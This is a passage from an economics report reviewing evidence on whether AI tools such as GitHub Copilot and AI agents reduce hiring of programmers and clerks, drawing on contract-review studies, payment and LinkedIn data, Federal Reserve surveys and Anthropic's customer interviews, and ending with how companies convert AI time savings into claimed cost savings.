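which is a fall of 29 percent, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39. (The −0.073 comes from quarterly data. The monthly data behind the 7.6 percent give a fall of 34 percent by the same division.) Economists call these firms compliers. The 29 percent applies only to them, and firms that rushed to buy Copilot in its first weeks may have reacted differently.

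The 7.6 percent fall is fairly good evidence that a review lowered hiring, since it is about twice its standard error and so unlikely to be chance. The 29 percent fall is only a rough estimate of how much Copilot lowered hiring at the firms that bought it because of a review, with a 95 percent interval that runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent.

Separations were 2.9 percent higher and technical headcount was 1.6 percent lower at reviewed firms, but neither difference is distinguishable from no change. The data rule out a rise in separations of more than about 12 percent. The decline in hiring should reduce headcount only slightly in a year. The average firm has 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month, so hiring 7.6 percent fewer means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2 percent of its technical staff. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the headcount gap would take about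 two years to become detectable in their data.

Copilot affects headcount, since complier firms hire about 16 fewer people per quarter. The economists describe this as less than 0.2 percent of headcount per quarter, but that is a share of all 8,000 or so employees, most of whom never work with code. As a share of the 823 technical workers, the reduction is about 2 percent per quarter, or nearly 8 percent over a year if the full effect lasted that long.

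The finding on separations is also uncertain, with an interval for compliers that runs from a fall of 28 percent to a rise of 89 percent. Separations here, as in the ADP records, include both layoffs and quits. People who lose a job may also leave it on their LinkedIn profiles until they find another. Revelio corrects for late updates on average, but this correction could miss a burst of layoffs at particular firms. The evidence favours reduced hiring over layoffs but does not rule out some layoffs.

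Reviewed firms seem to have hired less because they wanted fewer people, not because they struggled to find people with new skills. They advertised about 14 percent fewer technical jobs, though this estimate is only weakly significant, and their advertisements did not stay open noticeably longer.

### Junior programmers

To see which technical jobs Copilot affected, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read LinkedIn descriptions of jobs that began between 2018 and 2022 and estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and fixing code. The estimates were 47 percent for software engineers, 19 percent for infrastructure engineers and 5 percent for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware.

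Hiring fell for junior staff in occupations with more coding, but it did not fall reliably more among junior staff in general or across all staff in those occupations. Compliers hired about 40 percent fewer junior software engineers, though the interval around that estimate just reaches zero. The economists detected no fall for experienced software engineers or for systems and infrastructure engineers. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four of the occupations with the most coding and positive in the other four. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical recruits went into the four occupations with the most coding, and the economists estimate that adoption cuts this share to 52 percent.

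Firms kept hiring experienced software engineers but became more selective. New hires had about 1.3 more years since their first degree than earlier hires, and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a graduate degree. Firms also hired about 13 percent fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number promoted or transferred internally did not change detectably.

Raymond and Dillon suggest that a junior programmer's coding comes in separate assignments that someone else can specify and check with little effort. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to hand over because it involves design decisions and responsibility to other teams. An office has a similar division between clerks who key in standard claims and clerks who settle disputed ones. If the same logic applies there, an agent would reduce hiring of the first group and mostly not affect the second, although both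 may have the same occupation code and exposure score.

### Testing the design

The result depends on the assumption that a contract review changes hiring only through Copilot. If firms tend to set hiring budgets in the same month as their contract reviews, a review could coincide with a hiring cut unrelated to AI. The economists checked this by running the same comparison as if each review had happened a year earlier, before firms could buy Copilot.

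They report no effect on hiring from these pretend reviews. But the data for this test end in December 2022, so the test covers only two quarters after the pretend date, and the real effect was largest in the third and fourth quarters after a review. The table shows the change in log technical hires, with standard errors in brackets.

| Quarters after the review | Real review | Pretend review, one year earlier |
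|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 (0.020) | −0.006 (0.018) |
| 2 | −0.050 (0.031) | −0.033 (0.028) |
| 3 | −0.063 (0.039) | no data |
| 4 | −0.073 (0.051) | no data |

Two quarters after the pretend reviews, technical hiring had fallen two-thirds as much as it had after the real ones, and neither fall is distinguishable from zero. The test therefore does little to rule out a budget cycle as the cause for technical hiring as a whole. The evidence against a budget cycle is stronger for junior software engineers, whose hiring did not fall at all after the pretend reviews.

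In a second, more convincing test, the economists looked at accountants, whom 98 percent of the firms employ. A general hiring freeze or cost-cutting drive would have reduced hiring of accountants too, but firms hired no fewer of them after a review. A freeze confined to the technical departments would not explain the results either, because hiring held up for experienced engineers and for technical jobs with little coding.

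Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales staff used to pursue the biggest accounts at the start of the year. Allowing for separate trends by size and industry hardly changed the estimates.

### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at these firms began to fall in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy Copilot and just as the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. At firms that never bought Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7 percent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024.

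Across the whole sample, technical hires per quarter fell 29 percent, from 55.3 in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. These figures almost match the estimated effect on compliers, but only by coincidence. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10 percent of the drop to Copilot if they apply the small average effect of a review to every firm, 19 percent if they count only the compliers among the adopters, and 51 percent if they assume every adopter cut hiring as much as the compliers did.

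The economists conclude that general conditions explain at least half of the drop. This is reasonable, though 51 percent is not a true ceiling on the share due to AI adoption, since the keenest adopters may have cut hiring by more than the compliers. The remainder would also include some effects of AI, for example at any firm that stopped recruiting after its staff started using ChatGPT. The economists list higher interest rates, the correction of pandemic overhiring and changes in the tax treatment of software research as other possible causes.

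The study covers programmers at large firms and one generation of AI tools. Its data end in June 2025, before the business versions of two rival coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor, arrived in August and October of that year. Agents that complete a whole programming task may replace more junior work than Copilot's suggestions did, or start to replace senior work. The estimates also cannot separate the effect of time Copilot saved from the effect of time managers expected it to save. As in the ADP study, people these firms did not hire may have found similar work elsewhere.

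### Growing firms adopt first

Firms that eventually bought Copilot were already larger and growing faster before it existed. They had 10,754 employees on average, compared with 4,218 at firms that did not buy it. Their headcount grew by 10.5 percent in the year to September 2022, about twice as fast as at the other firms.

This kind of selection can make AI appear to both destroy and create jobs. Suppose two claims offices each start 2022 with 1,000 clerks, and 200 clerks leave each office every year. The first office is booming and hires 400 people in 2022 and 300 in 2023. The second hires 200 each year. At the start of 2023, the booming office buys an AI agent that turns out to be useless. The booming office's hiring falls by a quarter that year while the other's holds steady, so one analyst reports that the agent cuts hiring. The booming office's headcount rises from 1,200 to 1,300 while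 the other's stays at 1,000, so another analyst reports that the agent creates jobs.

Raymond and Dillon show the same thing in their own data, using the two comparisons common in other research. All figures are changes in logs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison, same 5,414 firms | Technical hires | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters before and after buying Copilot, against firms without it | −0.051 (0.009) | +0.018 (0.004) |
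| Eventual adopters against firms that never bought it, since November 2022 | −0.101 (0.014) | +0.067 (0.007) |
| Reviewed firms against firms awaiting review, after a year | −0.079 (0.038) | −0.016 (0.018) |

Both simple comparisons show hiring falling and headcount rising at firms that adopted AI. The rise in headcount reflects people whom adopters recruited during the 2021 boom and then kept, and it disappears when the economists compare firms by review date. Hiring still falls in that comparison. Studies that report faster headcount growth at firms with AI therefore deserve more suspicion than studies that report slower hiring.

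Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, cite research that found American firms that invested in AI in the 2010s grew faster than others. They also cite research that found workplaces more exposed to AI hired less during the same decade.

### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger, of Harvard, used the same kind of LinkedIn data for a much broader set of firms, more than 280,000 across the American economy. No purchase records exist on that scale, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms made up 3.7 percent of the sample but accounted for about 16 percent of its jobs.

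From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in step with junior employment at other firms. It began to fall in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9 percent lower, relative to other firms, six quarters later. Senior employment kept rising. Most of the junior decline came from a large drop in hiring. Juniors at adopting firms also became less likely to leave, whereas a wave of layoffs would have increased departures. They became slightly more likely to be promoted.

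The main weakness of Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is that many of the firms it counts as adopters in early 2023 did not advertise for an integrator until later, so it compares firms that would eventually adopt AI with firms that would not. They therefore also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of anything that affects both equally, and again found a drop of about 9 percent. But a hiring freeze shrinks the junior grades first, just as it shrinks the youngest age band. If adopters froze hiring in 2023 because they had recruited too many people in 2021, the resulting drop would still look like an effect of AI.

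Within adopting firms, junior employment fell about 7 percent more in occupations with high AI exposure scores than in those with low scores, which a general hiring freeze would not obviously cause. Tasks that AI can do also disappeared from adopters' advertisements for junior jobs but not from those for senior jobs. Junior employment at adopting firms did not respond more strongly to surprise changes in interest rates than junior employment at other firms. When adoption was dated by a firm's first advertisement for an AI integrator, junior employment started to fall about two quarters later and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters, with no sign of a gap beforehand.

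They admit that the first decline came suspiciously early, since firms could hardly have automated much junior work within months of ChatGPT's release. They attribute the decline to the forecast-driven hiring freeze described earlier, in which managers stop recruiting for work they expect AI to take over soon.

Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a note from the Federal Reserve Board, used a similar signal and found no reduction in hiring demand. They followed the online job advertisements of about a million American firms from September 2023 to November 2025 and measured adoption by the share of each firm's advertisements that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. Firms with a higher share advertised slightly more jobs in the following months. At the average share of 1.6 percent, the estimated effect is 0.04 to 0.13 percent more advertisements.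 The effect disappears at twelve months ahead.

This conflicts less with a fall in junior hiring than it seems to. Liu and Webber counted all of a firm's advertisements together and acknowledge that growth in some occupations may offset cuts in others. Technical staff make up about an eighth of the employees at the firms in the Copilot study. If their share of advertisements is similar, a 14 percent fall in technical advertisements would lower a firm's total by less than 2 percent. The total would also not show the changes Wang and colleagues found in the mix of jobs advertised and in the tasks within them.

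The two Fed economists also compared industries, using a Census Bureau survey of businesses' AI use. The estimates were mostly positive but too imprecise to show whether industries with more adoption had more or fewer job advertisements. At a lag of six months, for example, an industry with adoption ten percentage points higher had between roughly 4 percent fewer and 3 percent more advertisements. The economists do not interpret any of their estimates as causal.

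Job advertisements for AI specialists are a poor measure of whether firms have adopted AI for clerical work, because an insurer that buys a finished AI claims agent from a software company may never need to hire a specialist.

### Firms that pay for AI

Payment records avoid that problem. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used data from Ramp, an American company that processes corporate card and bill payments, and matched 21,559 of its client firms to Revelio's records. Two of the three authors work for Ramp and the third works for Revelio. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in three consecutive months.

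One study divided adopters by AI spending per employee and compared each group with firms in the same group that had not yet adopted. Over the first two years, headcount at the third that spent the most was 10.2 percent higher, and entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher. Headcount at the other two-thirds did not change detectably. The study concludes that AI adoption is not producing layoffs, and advises young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI.

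The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and spent about $34 per employee a month on AI, while the others spent less than $3. A 12 percent gain in entry-level staff is about one extra person per firm. A third of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted AI. The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. In finance and insurance, the estimate for heavy spenders was slightly negative.

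Comparing early adopters with later ones removes the differences between firms that buy AI and firms that never do, but it doesn't account for why a firm buys when it does. A start-up that has just raised money may subscribe to AI tools and hire ten people in the same few months, and a firm that raises money a year later does both a year later. The estimates seem to fit this pattern. The gap in headcount grew to about 32 percent after 18 months and 57 percent after 24, which is a large effect to attribute to spending of $34 per employee a month. Even before adoption, headcount at heavy spenders differed from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested, and entry-level headcount differed in 2 of them. A fixed contract date prevents this problem, but the payment records have no equivalent.

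The authors also did not report hires and separations, so growth in headcount could hide some layoffs.

In these studies, the findings on heavy spenders come closest to evidence about AI agents. Kharazian and colleagues found that firms that spent more per employee tended to buy coding agents and direct access to AI models, while light spenders mostly bought chat subscriptions. Small firms that bought the more capable tools did not shrink.

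Payment records can also reveal cuts that headcount misses, for example when a firm spends less on freelancers or, like the claims office, ends a contract for temporary clerks. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's data to study spending on online marketplaces for freelance work. According to Kharazian and colleagues' summary, firms that had relied heavily on freelancers adopted AI more intensively after ChatGPT's release and cut their spending on freelancers. They spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers.

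### What selection leaves unexplained

Selection explains much of the contrast between growing headcount and shrinking hiring, but not every disagreement between studies. The hardest to reconcile is between studies of the same product, GitHub Copilot. Baird, Carpanelli, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Firms' GitHub Copilot Adoption and Labor Market Outcomes for Software Engineers*, found that firms that adopted Copilot were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. New hires listed about 5 percent more non-programming skills and no fewer coding skills.

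All four authors work for LinkedIn or GitHub, and they used both companies' records. According to Probabl's interview with Carpanelli, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, the sample covers tens of thousands of enterprises over six years.

If growing firms adopted first, that would produce a result like this. But when Raymond and Dillon made the simple comparison in their own data, adopters hired fewer technical workers, so selection cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the difference may come from how hiring is measured. Raymond and Dillon found no change in whether a firm hired anyone in a given month, but a fall in how many people it hired. A bank that cuts its intake from eight engineers a month to five still hires someone every month. The samples probably matter too, since the tens of thousands of enterprises in one study must include many smaller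 than the 5,414 in the other. The two studies do contradict each other on junior engineers, and the one with the fixed dates is more likely to be measuring an effect of Copilot.

Differences in firm size might explain why some of the other results conflict. A small software company that can build more may hire people to develop and sell additional products, while a large bank may need fewer people to maintain its existing systems. Raymond and Dillon expect that smaller and younger firms could expand as software gets cheaper. However, among Kharazian and colleagues' lighter spenders, which had 193 employees on average, the share of entry-level staff fell by half a percentage point, in the same direction as at the large firms. No study of small firms has yet used a design as good as the contract reviews, so it is unclear how much of their growth AI caused.

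Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard is harder to reconcile with these findings. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, it found effects of less than 1 percent and no reduction in demand for novices. The French survey described in the last section likewise found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Early studies of total employment would miss a change confined to recruitment, as the Copilot study nearly did. Many firms may also have changed little. Rice and Guerrini (2026), economists at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, list reasons why large gains on individual tasks may not improve a firm's results, including the cost of reorganising and delays before output responds.

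The evidence on clerks from adopting firms is limited. Kharazian and colleagues estimate that heavy spenders had 7.8 percent more administrative staff and 6.3 percent more customer service staff after adoption, but these firms were tiny, and the timing problem applies here too. At the lighter spenders, administrative headcount did not change, and customer service headcount was 2 percent lower, which is within the margin of error. The share of their staff in customer service fell by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is statistically significant. These figures come from online professional profiles, which cover engineers much better than they cover telephone staff.

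The contract-review method would work for clerical software. Raymond and Dillon note that many vendors sell new AI products to existing customers at scheduled reviews. If a supplier of claims software began offering an agent to insurers when their contracts came up for renewal, researchers could use the renewal dates to make the same comparison for claims clerks.

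## Employer surveys and interviews

Until someone runs the renewal-date comparison for claims clerks, the most direct way to find out whether an employer hired fewer of them because of AI is to ask the employer. Payroll files don't record decisions not to recruit a clerk, but the manager who made the decision may remember it.

But the manager then has to estimate how many people the employer would have hired without AI. Suppose the invented claims office planned 250 hires and made 150. Its agent took over the work of 50 clerks, and the other 50 vacancies disappeared because a large broker moved its business elsewhere. If a surveyor asks whether the office hired fewer people than it would have without AI, the manager can truthfully say yes. So can a manager whose agent accounts for only five of the 100 missing hires. A manager whose agent accounts for 95 may still blame the broker, since losing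 a big customer is more memorable than software that slowly got better. The answer also depends on who responds, because a finance director may not know that a department head left two posts empty in the spring.

### The New York Fed's August surveys

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August since 2024. Since 2025 it has asked whether they hired fewer workers than they would have without AI, which almost exactly matches the definition of an avoided hire. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports the latest answers, which cover the previous six months. Among service firms that used AI, about 15 percent had hired fewer people because of it, 13 percent had hired more, 4 percent had laid people off, and just over a third had retrained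 staff. Among manufacturers that used AI, a handful had hired fewer people because of it and more than 20 percent had retrained staff, but none had laid anyone off or hired more.

These percentages leave out firms that don't use AI, and that group shrank a lot in a year. Multiplying each percentage by the share of firms that use AI gives a rough figure for all service firms.

| Service firms | August 2025 | August 2026 |
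|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 40% | 61% |
| Hired fewer people because of AI, among firms that use it | 12% | 15% |
| Hired fewer people because of AI, among all firms | about 5% | about 9% |
| Laid people off because of AI, among firms that use it | 1% | 4% |
| Laid people off because of AI, among all firms | under 0.5% | about 2.5% |

The bank's economists call 12 and 15 percent similar, which seems fair for firms that use AI. But the share of all service firms that hired less because of AI nearly doubled, and more than half of that rise came from more firms using AI.

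Most of these firms use AI lightly. At the median service firm with AI, 17 percent of workers use it, and three-quarters of service firms describe their investment as minimal to modest, which can mean only free tools. Insurers that use agents to handle routine claims are probably rare in this sample, so the survey provides little evidence about how such insurers change their hiring.

The blog post stresses that firms retrain workers far more often than they replace them. That is true as a count of firms, but one firm can do both, and the count ignores scale, so a firm that holds an afternoon workshop on chatbots counts as much as one that leaves ten posts unfilled. Most of the retraining helped people do their existing jobs, and it ranged from outside consultants to informal show-and-tell sessions. The closest the survey comes to an example from clerical work is a firm that used AI for accounts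 payable and receivable, with a person overseeing it.

The same survey result on the share of firms that changed their hiring can reflect a net fall or a net rise in hires. Take 100 service firms that use AI, of which 15 hired fewer people and 13 hired more. If each of the 15 avoided ten hires and each of the 13 added one specialist to run the new tools, the group made 137 fewer hires. If each of the 15 avoided one hire and each of the 13 added ten people, the group made 115 more. The first case is somewhat more likely if the firms that cut back are the large ones, and there is some evidence below that large firms expect bigger cuts.

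Even if firms added as many workers because of AI as they chose not to hire, the new jobs would go to different people. The bank's economists say firms added workers to help them use AI, and a bookkeeping clerk who did not get an offer is seldom a candidate for that job. Liberty Street Economics reported that the cuts in hiring in the 2025 survey fell mainly on jobs that require a college degree. Many clerical jobs do not require one, so clerks may make up a small part of even the 15 percent.

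### Executives in four countries

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University, which run regular panels of executives. The American and British respondents are unpaid and recruited by telephone to confirm who they are, which matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

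More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, although 69 percent of the firms were using AI in some form. The share reporting no effect ranged from 81 percent in Australia to 95 percent in Germany.

That seems to leave little room for avoided hiring, but the wording matters. The New York Fed asks about hires a firm would otherwise have made. Yotzov and colleagues ask about AI's impact on the number of employees, which executives can reasonably interpret in two ways. In the invented office's 50-clerk case, headcount stays at 1,000 all year. An executive who compares this January with last January will report no impact, while one who compares headcount with the 1,050 in the hiring plan will report a small negative impact.

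The executives chose among five answers, from an increase of more than 5 percent to a decrease of more than 5 percent. To get an average, the economists counted each large change as 7.5 percent and each small one as 2.5 percent. The resulting average effect of AI over the past three years was essentially zero, slightly negative in the UK (−0.14 percent) and the US (−0.09 percent) and slightly positive in Germany and Australia.

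For the next three years, by contrast, about 63 percent of firms expected AI to have no effect on jobs, 18 percent expected a small cut and 8 percent a large one. That leaves roughly 11 percent who expected AI to add jobs. The average expected cut was 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British firms expected to cut 1.4 percent of jobs and American firms 1.2 percent. Larger firms in the UK expected bigger cuts.

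These averages are sensitive to the 7.5 percent assumption, which counts an executive who plans to halve the workforce the same as one who plans to trim it by 6 percent. If the firms in the bottom category cut by 15 percent on average, the overall expected loss would be about 1.3 percent instead of 0.7 percent. The forecasts also leave out jobs at firms that do not exist yet, as the economists point out, and any jobs created when people spend the income AI generates.

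Some of the British executives also said how they expected the reduction to happen, with around two-thirds coming from hiring fewer people and the rest from more existing employees leaving. This is the only figure from a large survey that splits AI's expected effect this way, and it rests on few answers. The economists asked only a sixth of the British sample, and within that group only firms that expected AI to reduce employment. The panel yields about 2,500 responses a month, so if roughly a quarter expected cuts, as in the four countries together, about a hundred firms answered. The question also does not separate layoffs from resignations that an employer encourages.

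It is slightly puzzling that the share from hiring isn't larger. At the 2025 American quit rate of 2.0 percent a month, the cut that American executives expect over three years is smaller than one month's quits. A firm could shrink by 10 percent over those three years by leaving about one in seven quits unfilled. British firms may lose staff more slowly, but probably not so slowly that they need exits for a third of a cut of this size. The more likely reason is the mismatch in the invented office, where the people who leave are not the people whose work the agent does.

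Yotzov and colleagues also put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over the next three years. The executives' forecast deserves more weight because executives, unlike most employees, know the hiring plan. But the disagreement shows how much the forecast depends on who is asked.

### Forecast cuts and reported cuts

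Executives have predicted AI job cuts for several years, so some of their predictions can be compared with what firms later reported. Fortune (2025) reported that 1 percent of service firms using AI in the New York Fed's survey had laid people off, while 13 percent expected to in the coming months, about the same share as a year earlier. The newsletter article *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes a similar pattern in McKinsey's yearly survey.

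| Survey and question | Expected | Reported a year later |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, layoffs, forecast in 2024 | about 13% | 1% |
| New York Fed, layoffs, forecast in 2025 | 13% | 4% |
| New York Fed, fewer hires, forecast in 2025 | nearly 25% | 15% |
| McKinsey, smaller workforce, forecast in 2025 | 32% | 14% |

Reported cuts were smaller than forecast every time, though forecasts of reduced hiring were closer than forecasts of layoffs. Attrition may be one explanation. A manager who expects in August to lay off ten people may find by February that ten have resigned, and then not replace them, so the firm cuts hiring instead of laying people off. It is just as possible that the tools did less than managers had hoped, or that firms took longer to install them.

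None of these comparisons is exact. The New York Fed's hiring forecast came from firms that planned to use AI, while the later figure covers firms that did use it. The periods also differ, because firms surveyed in August 2025 forecast the six months to February 2026, while the August 2026 survey covers the six months after that. A layoff in November 2025 would fulfil the forecast but not appear in the later survey. The McKinsey percentages are shares of respondents, who may not be the same people in both years.

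Yotzov and colleagues defend their forecasts by showing that executives in their panels predict their own firm's sales and headcount a year ahead quite accurately. This is a good reason to trust the executives on headcount, but a weaker reason to trust them on AI's share of the change. Firms record total headcount but not AI's share, so an executive can overestimate that share every year without finding out.

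In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8 percent over three years. By the turn of the year, they expected a reduction of 1.4 percent.

### Anthropic's interviews with its customers

Interviews are better than tick-box surveys for learning how a firm came to hire fewer people. Anthropic's *Working with AI*, by Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, published in November 2026, draws on 66 anonymous interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, describes the companies as American enterprise customers, including start-ups built around AI, century-old firms, manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers.

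Two-thirds of the companies, or about 39, said they were hiring less because of AI. Ten had hired more, mainly to roll out the tools. Only two described eliminating a job and letting go of the person who held it. Five others had dismissed people who firmly resisted using AI, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Those dismissals don't count as layoffs here because the reason was the workers' conduct.

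Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reduced hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, while about a third came from posts left empty after people resigned. Growth without extra staff is the 50-clerk case in the invented office example. If the interviews are representative, it is the most common way AI reduces employment and also the hardest to detect. An analyst who counted only unfilled departures would miss most of the reduction in hiring.

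One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Neely reports that the company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent, while Huxiu reports that management hoped for a 90 percent cut in the following year's hiring and a doubling of each reviewer's speed. Managers soon found it hard to persuade people to take on twice the work. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still needed more than ten, and management considered giving reviewers gift cards as encouragement.

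A company can cut planned hiring by 90 percent even if the agent does far less than 90 percent of the work. The invented office planned to hire 250 people to reach 1,050 clerks. If it hires only 25, it ends the year with 825 clerks, each of whom has to do about 27 percent more work than planned. If the agent doubled everyone's speed, the office would need only 525 clerks but would still have 800 after a complete hiring freeze. A company that doubles its reviewers' speed and still wants a few recruits must expect many more documents or very high turnover. So this case is compatible with a modest gain from the agent, and if the reviewers don't speed up, the company will have to hire after all.

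The start-ups gave the largest estimates. Six of them thought they would need, on average, four times as many employees without AI. One chief operating officer spent 90 percent of his operating budget on AI usage and 10 percent on people, and saw no reason to hire for back-office work that he thought AI could almost entirely automate. These figures are hard to interpret as avoided hires. A start-up with ten employees never had the money for forty, and without AI it might have stayed small, chosen another product or never opened. The fourfold figure instead measures how much work the founders think AI does.

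Some of the time AI saved did not affect hiring plans because employees hid it. One executive found that staff would not tell him how much time they were saving because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some people at companies he had invested in were working half days. Experts who had to write an agent's instructions had a different reason to hold back, the risk of being replaced, and one compared helping with the project to building his own coffin. This is the morale problem from the earlier discussion of dismissal costs, and it means managers' answers may understate what the tools can already do. Employees seem to have been right that they had little to gain by reporting the savings. Among uses of AI where interviewees described a clear benefit, 55 percent increased the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs, while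 only 7 percent directly benefited staff and 1 percent gave them more time off.

A few firms had thought about what happens to training when juniors' tasks disappear. One decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now have AI write their database queries. Neely objects that juniors learn to question results by writing and defending those queries. A law firm kept its junior lawyers, who now learn by reviewing AI drafts alongside senior colleagues. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that Anthropic's hiring has moved towards the first approach, with a smaller share of junior technical positions.

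Anthropic interviewed its own customers about the effects of a product it sells, and both main findings suit it. The finding that customers need fewer new staff appeals to finance directors, and the finding that they rarely lay people off reassures others. But the researchers also published unflattering material, including hidden time savings, the dismissal of staff who resisted AI, and colleagues who flooded the IT department with pages of AI-written instructions. The choice of companies is a bigger problem than bias in the reporting. The researchers say they chose companies for range, not to represent the economy, so the two-thirds figure from the sample of 58 cannot be projected onto American firms in general.

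The small number of interviews is another limit. The 66 interviews covered 58 companies, so at least 50 companies were represented by one person, who might run engineering and know nothing about hiring in accounts. People who had lost their jobs were the most likely to mention a layoff, but they were no longer at the companies to be interviewed.

Two-thirds of Anthropic's customers report hiring less, compared with 15 percent of AI-using service firms around New York. Differences in AI use help explain the gap. Anthropic's enterprise customers have paid for AI and probably use it more heavily, whereas only one in six workers uses it at the typical New York service firm with AI. Interviewers can also draw out hiring decisions that managers would not think of when filling in a form, and the New York question covers only six months. Other firms may also hire less as they use AI more. But the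 gap could also reflect selection, if companies that already planned to grow without hiring are the ones that sign large AI contracts. Unlike the Copilot study, the interviews and surveys have no way to separate these two explanations.

### Contractors and offshore staff

Nine of the 58 companies had cut outside contractors, more than four times as many as had eliminated a job and laid off the person in it. The nine ended or reduced contracts for software development, customer service and legal work, and many of the affected workers were overseas. A financial company dropped more than 100 offshore data and development contractors. An executive at another company said it had fired its overseas design agency because AI was faster, better and cheaper.

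These cuts fit the earlier argument about dismissal costs, but they complicate the finding that AI causes few layoffs. According to Faisal, the researchers found very few domestic layoffs, but a single company's offshore cut ended the work of more than 100 people at once. The researchers say these cuts may be an early warning for the business services industry that does office work for foreign clients. Customer service, which is clerical work, is a large part of that industry.

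Nine companies are too few to show how common this is, and the New York Fed asks firms only about their own workforces. A service firm that hired as usual but ended a call-centre contract abroad could therefore correctly answer that AI had changed neither its hiring nor its layoffs.

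## Companies' own accounts of AI agents and savings

Companies have reason to sound efficient when they describe their AI savings to investors and reporters. But they publish accounts and staff numbers, so outsiders can check some of the claims. Companies may express savings in hours, jobs or money, and converting one into another takes assumptions that they seldom mention in presentations.

### Hours, posts and money

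Suppose the 1,000 clerks in the invented claims office write 400,000 letters a year, and the office buys an AI assistant that drafts them. Managers estimate that each draft saves three minutes, which adds up to 20,000 hours a year. They convert the hours into full-time equivalents, the number of full-time workers needed to cover those hours, and get about 11 posts at 1,800 hours a year each. A clerk costs $60,000 a year with taxes and benefits, and the assistant costs $300 per clerk.

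| Invented claims office, one year | Slide for the board | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on letters | 20,000 hours saved | no entry |
| Staff | 11 full-time equivalents saved | 1,000 clerks before and after |
| Clerks' pay | $667,000 saved | $60 million before and after |
| AI licences | not mentioned | $300,000 of new spending |

The slide is right that the clerks finish their letters sooner. But each clerk gains only 20 hours a year, less than half an hour a week, and the office can't stop paying for half an hour of everybody's time. To save on salaries, managers would have to spread the work of 11 clerks among the others and leave 11 posts empty as people quit. If the office pays for overtime or temporary staff, it could cut those instead and save money within weeks. If managers do nothing, customers may get their letters a day earlier, which is useful but does not lower costs.

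The slide's savings estimate depends on the three minutes saved. If clerks spend one of those minutes checking the draft, the estimate drops to about 13,300 hours, or seven posts.

Finance departments distinguish cost cuts, which are reductions in an expense from the previous year, from avoided costs, which are expenses the firm believes it would otherwise have had. Reduced hiring can produce either. If 11 clerks quit and the office replaces none of them, payroll falls, which is a cost cut without any layoffs. If the office takes on more work without hiring the extra clerks it would have needed, payroll stays flat, and the saving is an avoided cost that can be measured only against a plan.

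That creates a reason to inflate the hiring plan. In the 50-clerk case, the office would have hired 250 people without the agent and hires 200 with it. Suppose department heads had asked for 320 because they expected the finance director to cut whatever they requested.

| Invented claims office | Realistic plan | Padded plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hires planned | 250 | 320 |
| Hires made | 200 | 200 |
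| Avoided hires reported | 50 | 120 |
| Cost avoided in a full year | $3.0 million | $7.2 million |

The office has the same staff and payroll in both columns. An auditor would not catch the difference between them, because a hiring plan is not part of the accounts. An honest plan drawn up before a large customer left will overstate avoided hires as much as a padded one. Both columns also overstate the first year's savings, since new clerks would have arrived month by month and earned about half a year's pay on average.

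Revenue per employee can be calculated without a company's hiring plan, because listed companies publish both revenue and headcount. But it can rise without any automation. If a company with $100 million of revenue and 1,000 staff moves 200 of them to a contractor, its revenue per employee rises from $100,000 to $125,000.

### IBM and Klarna

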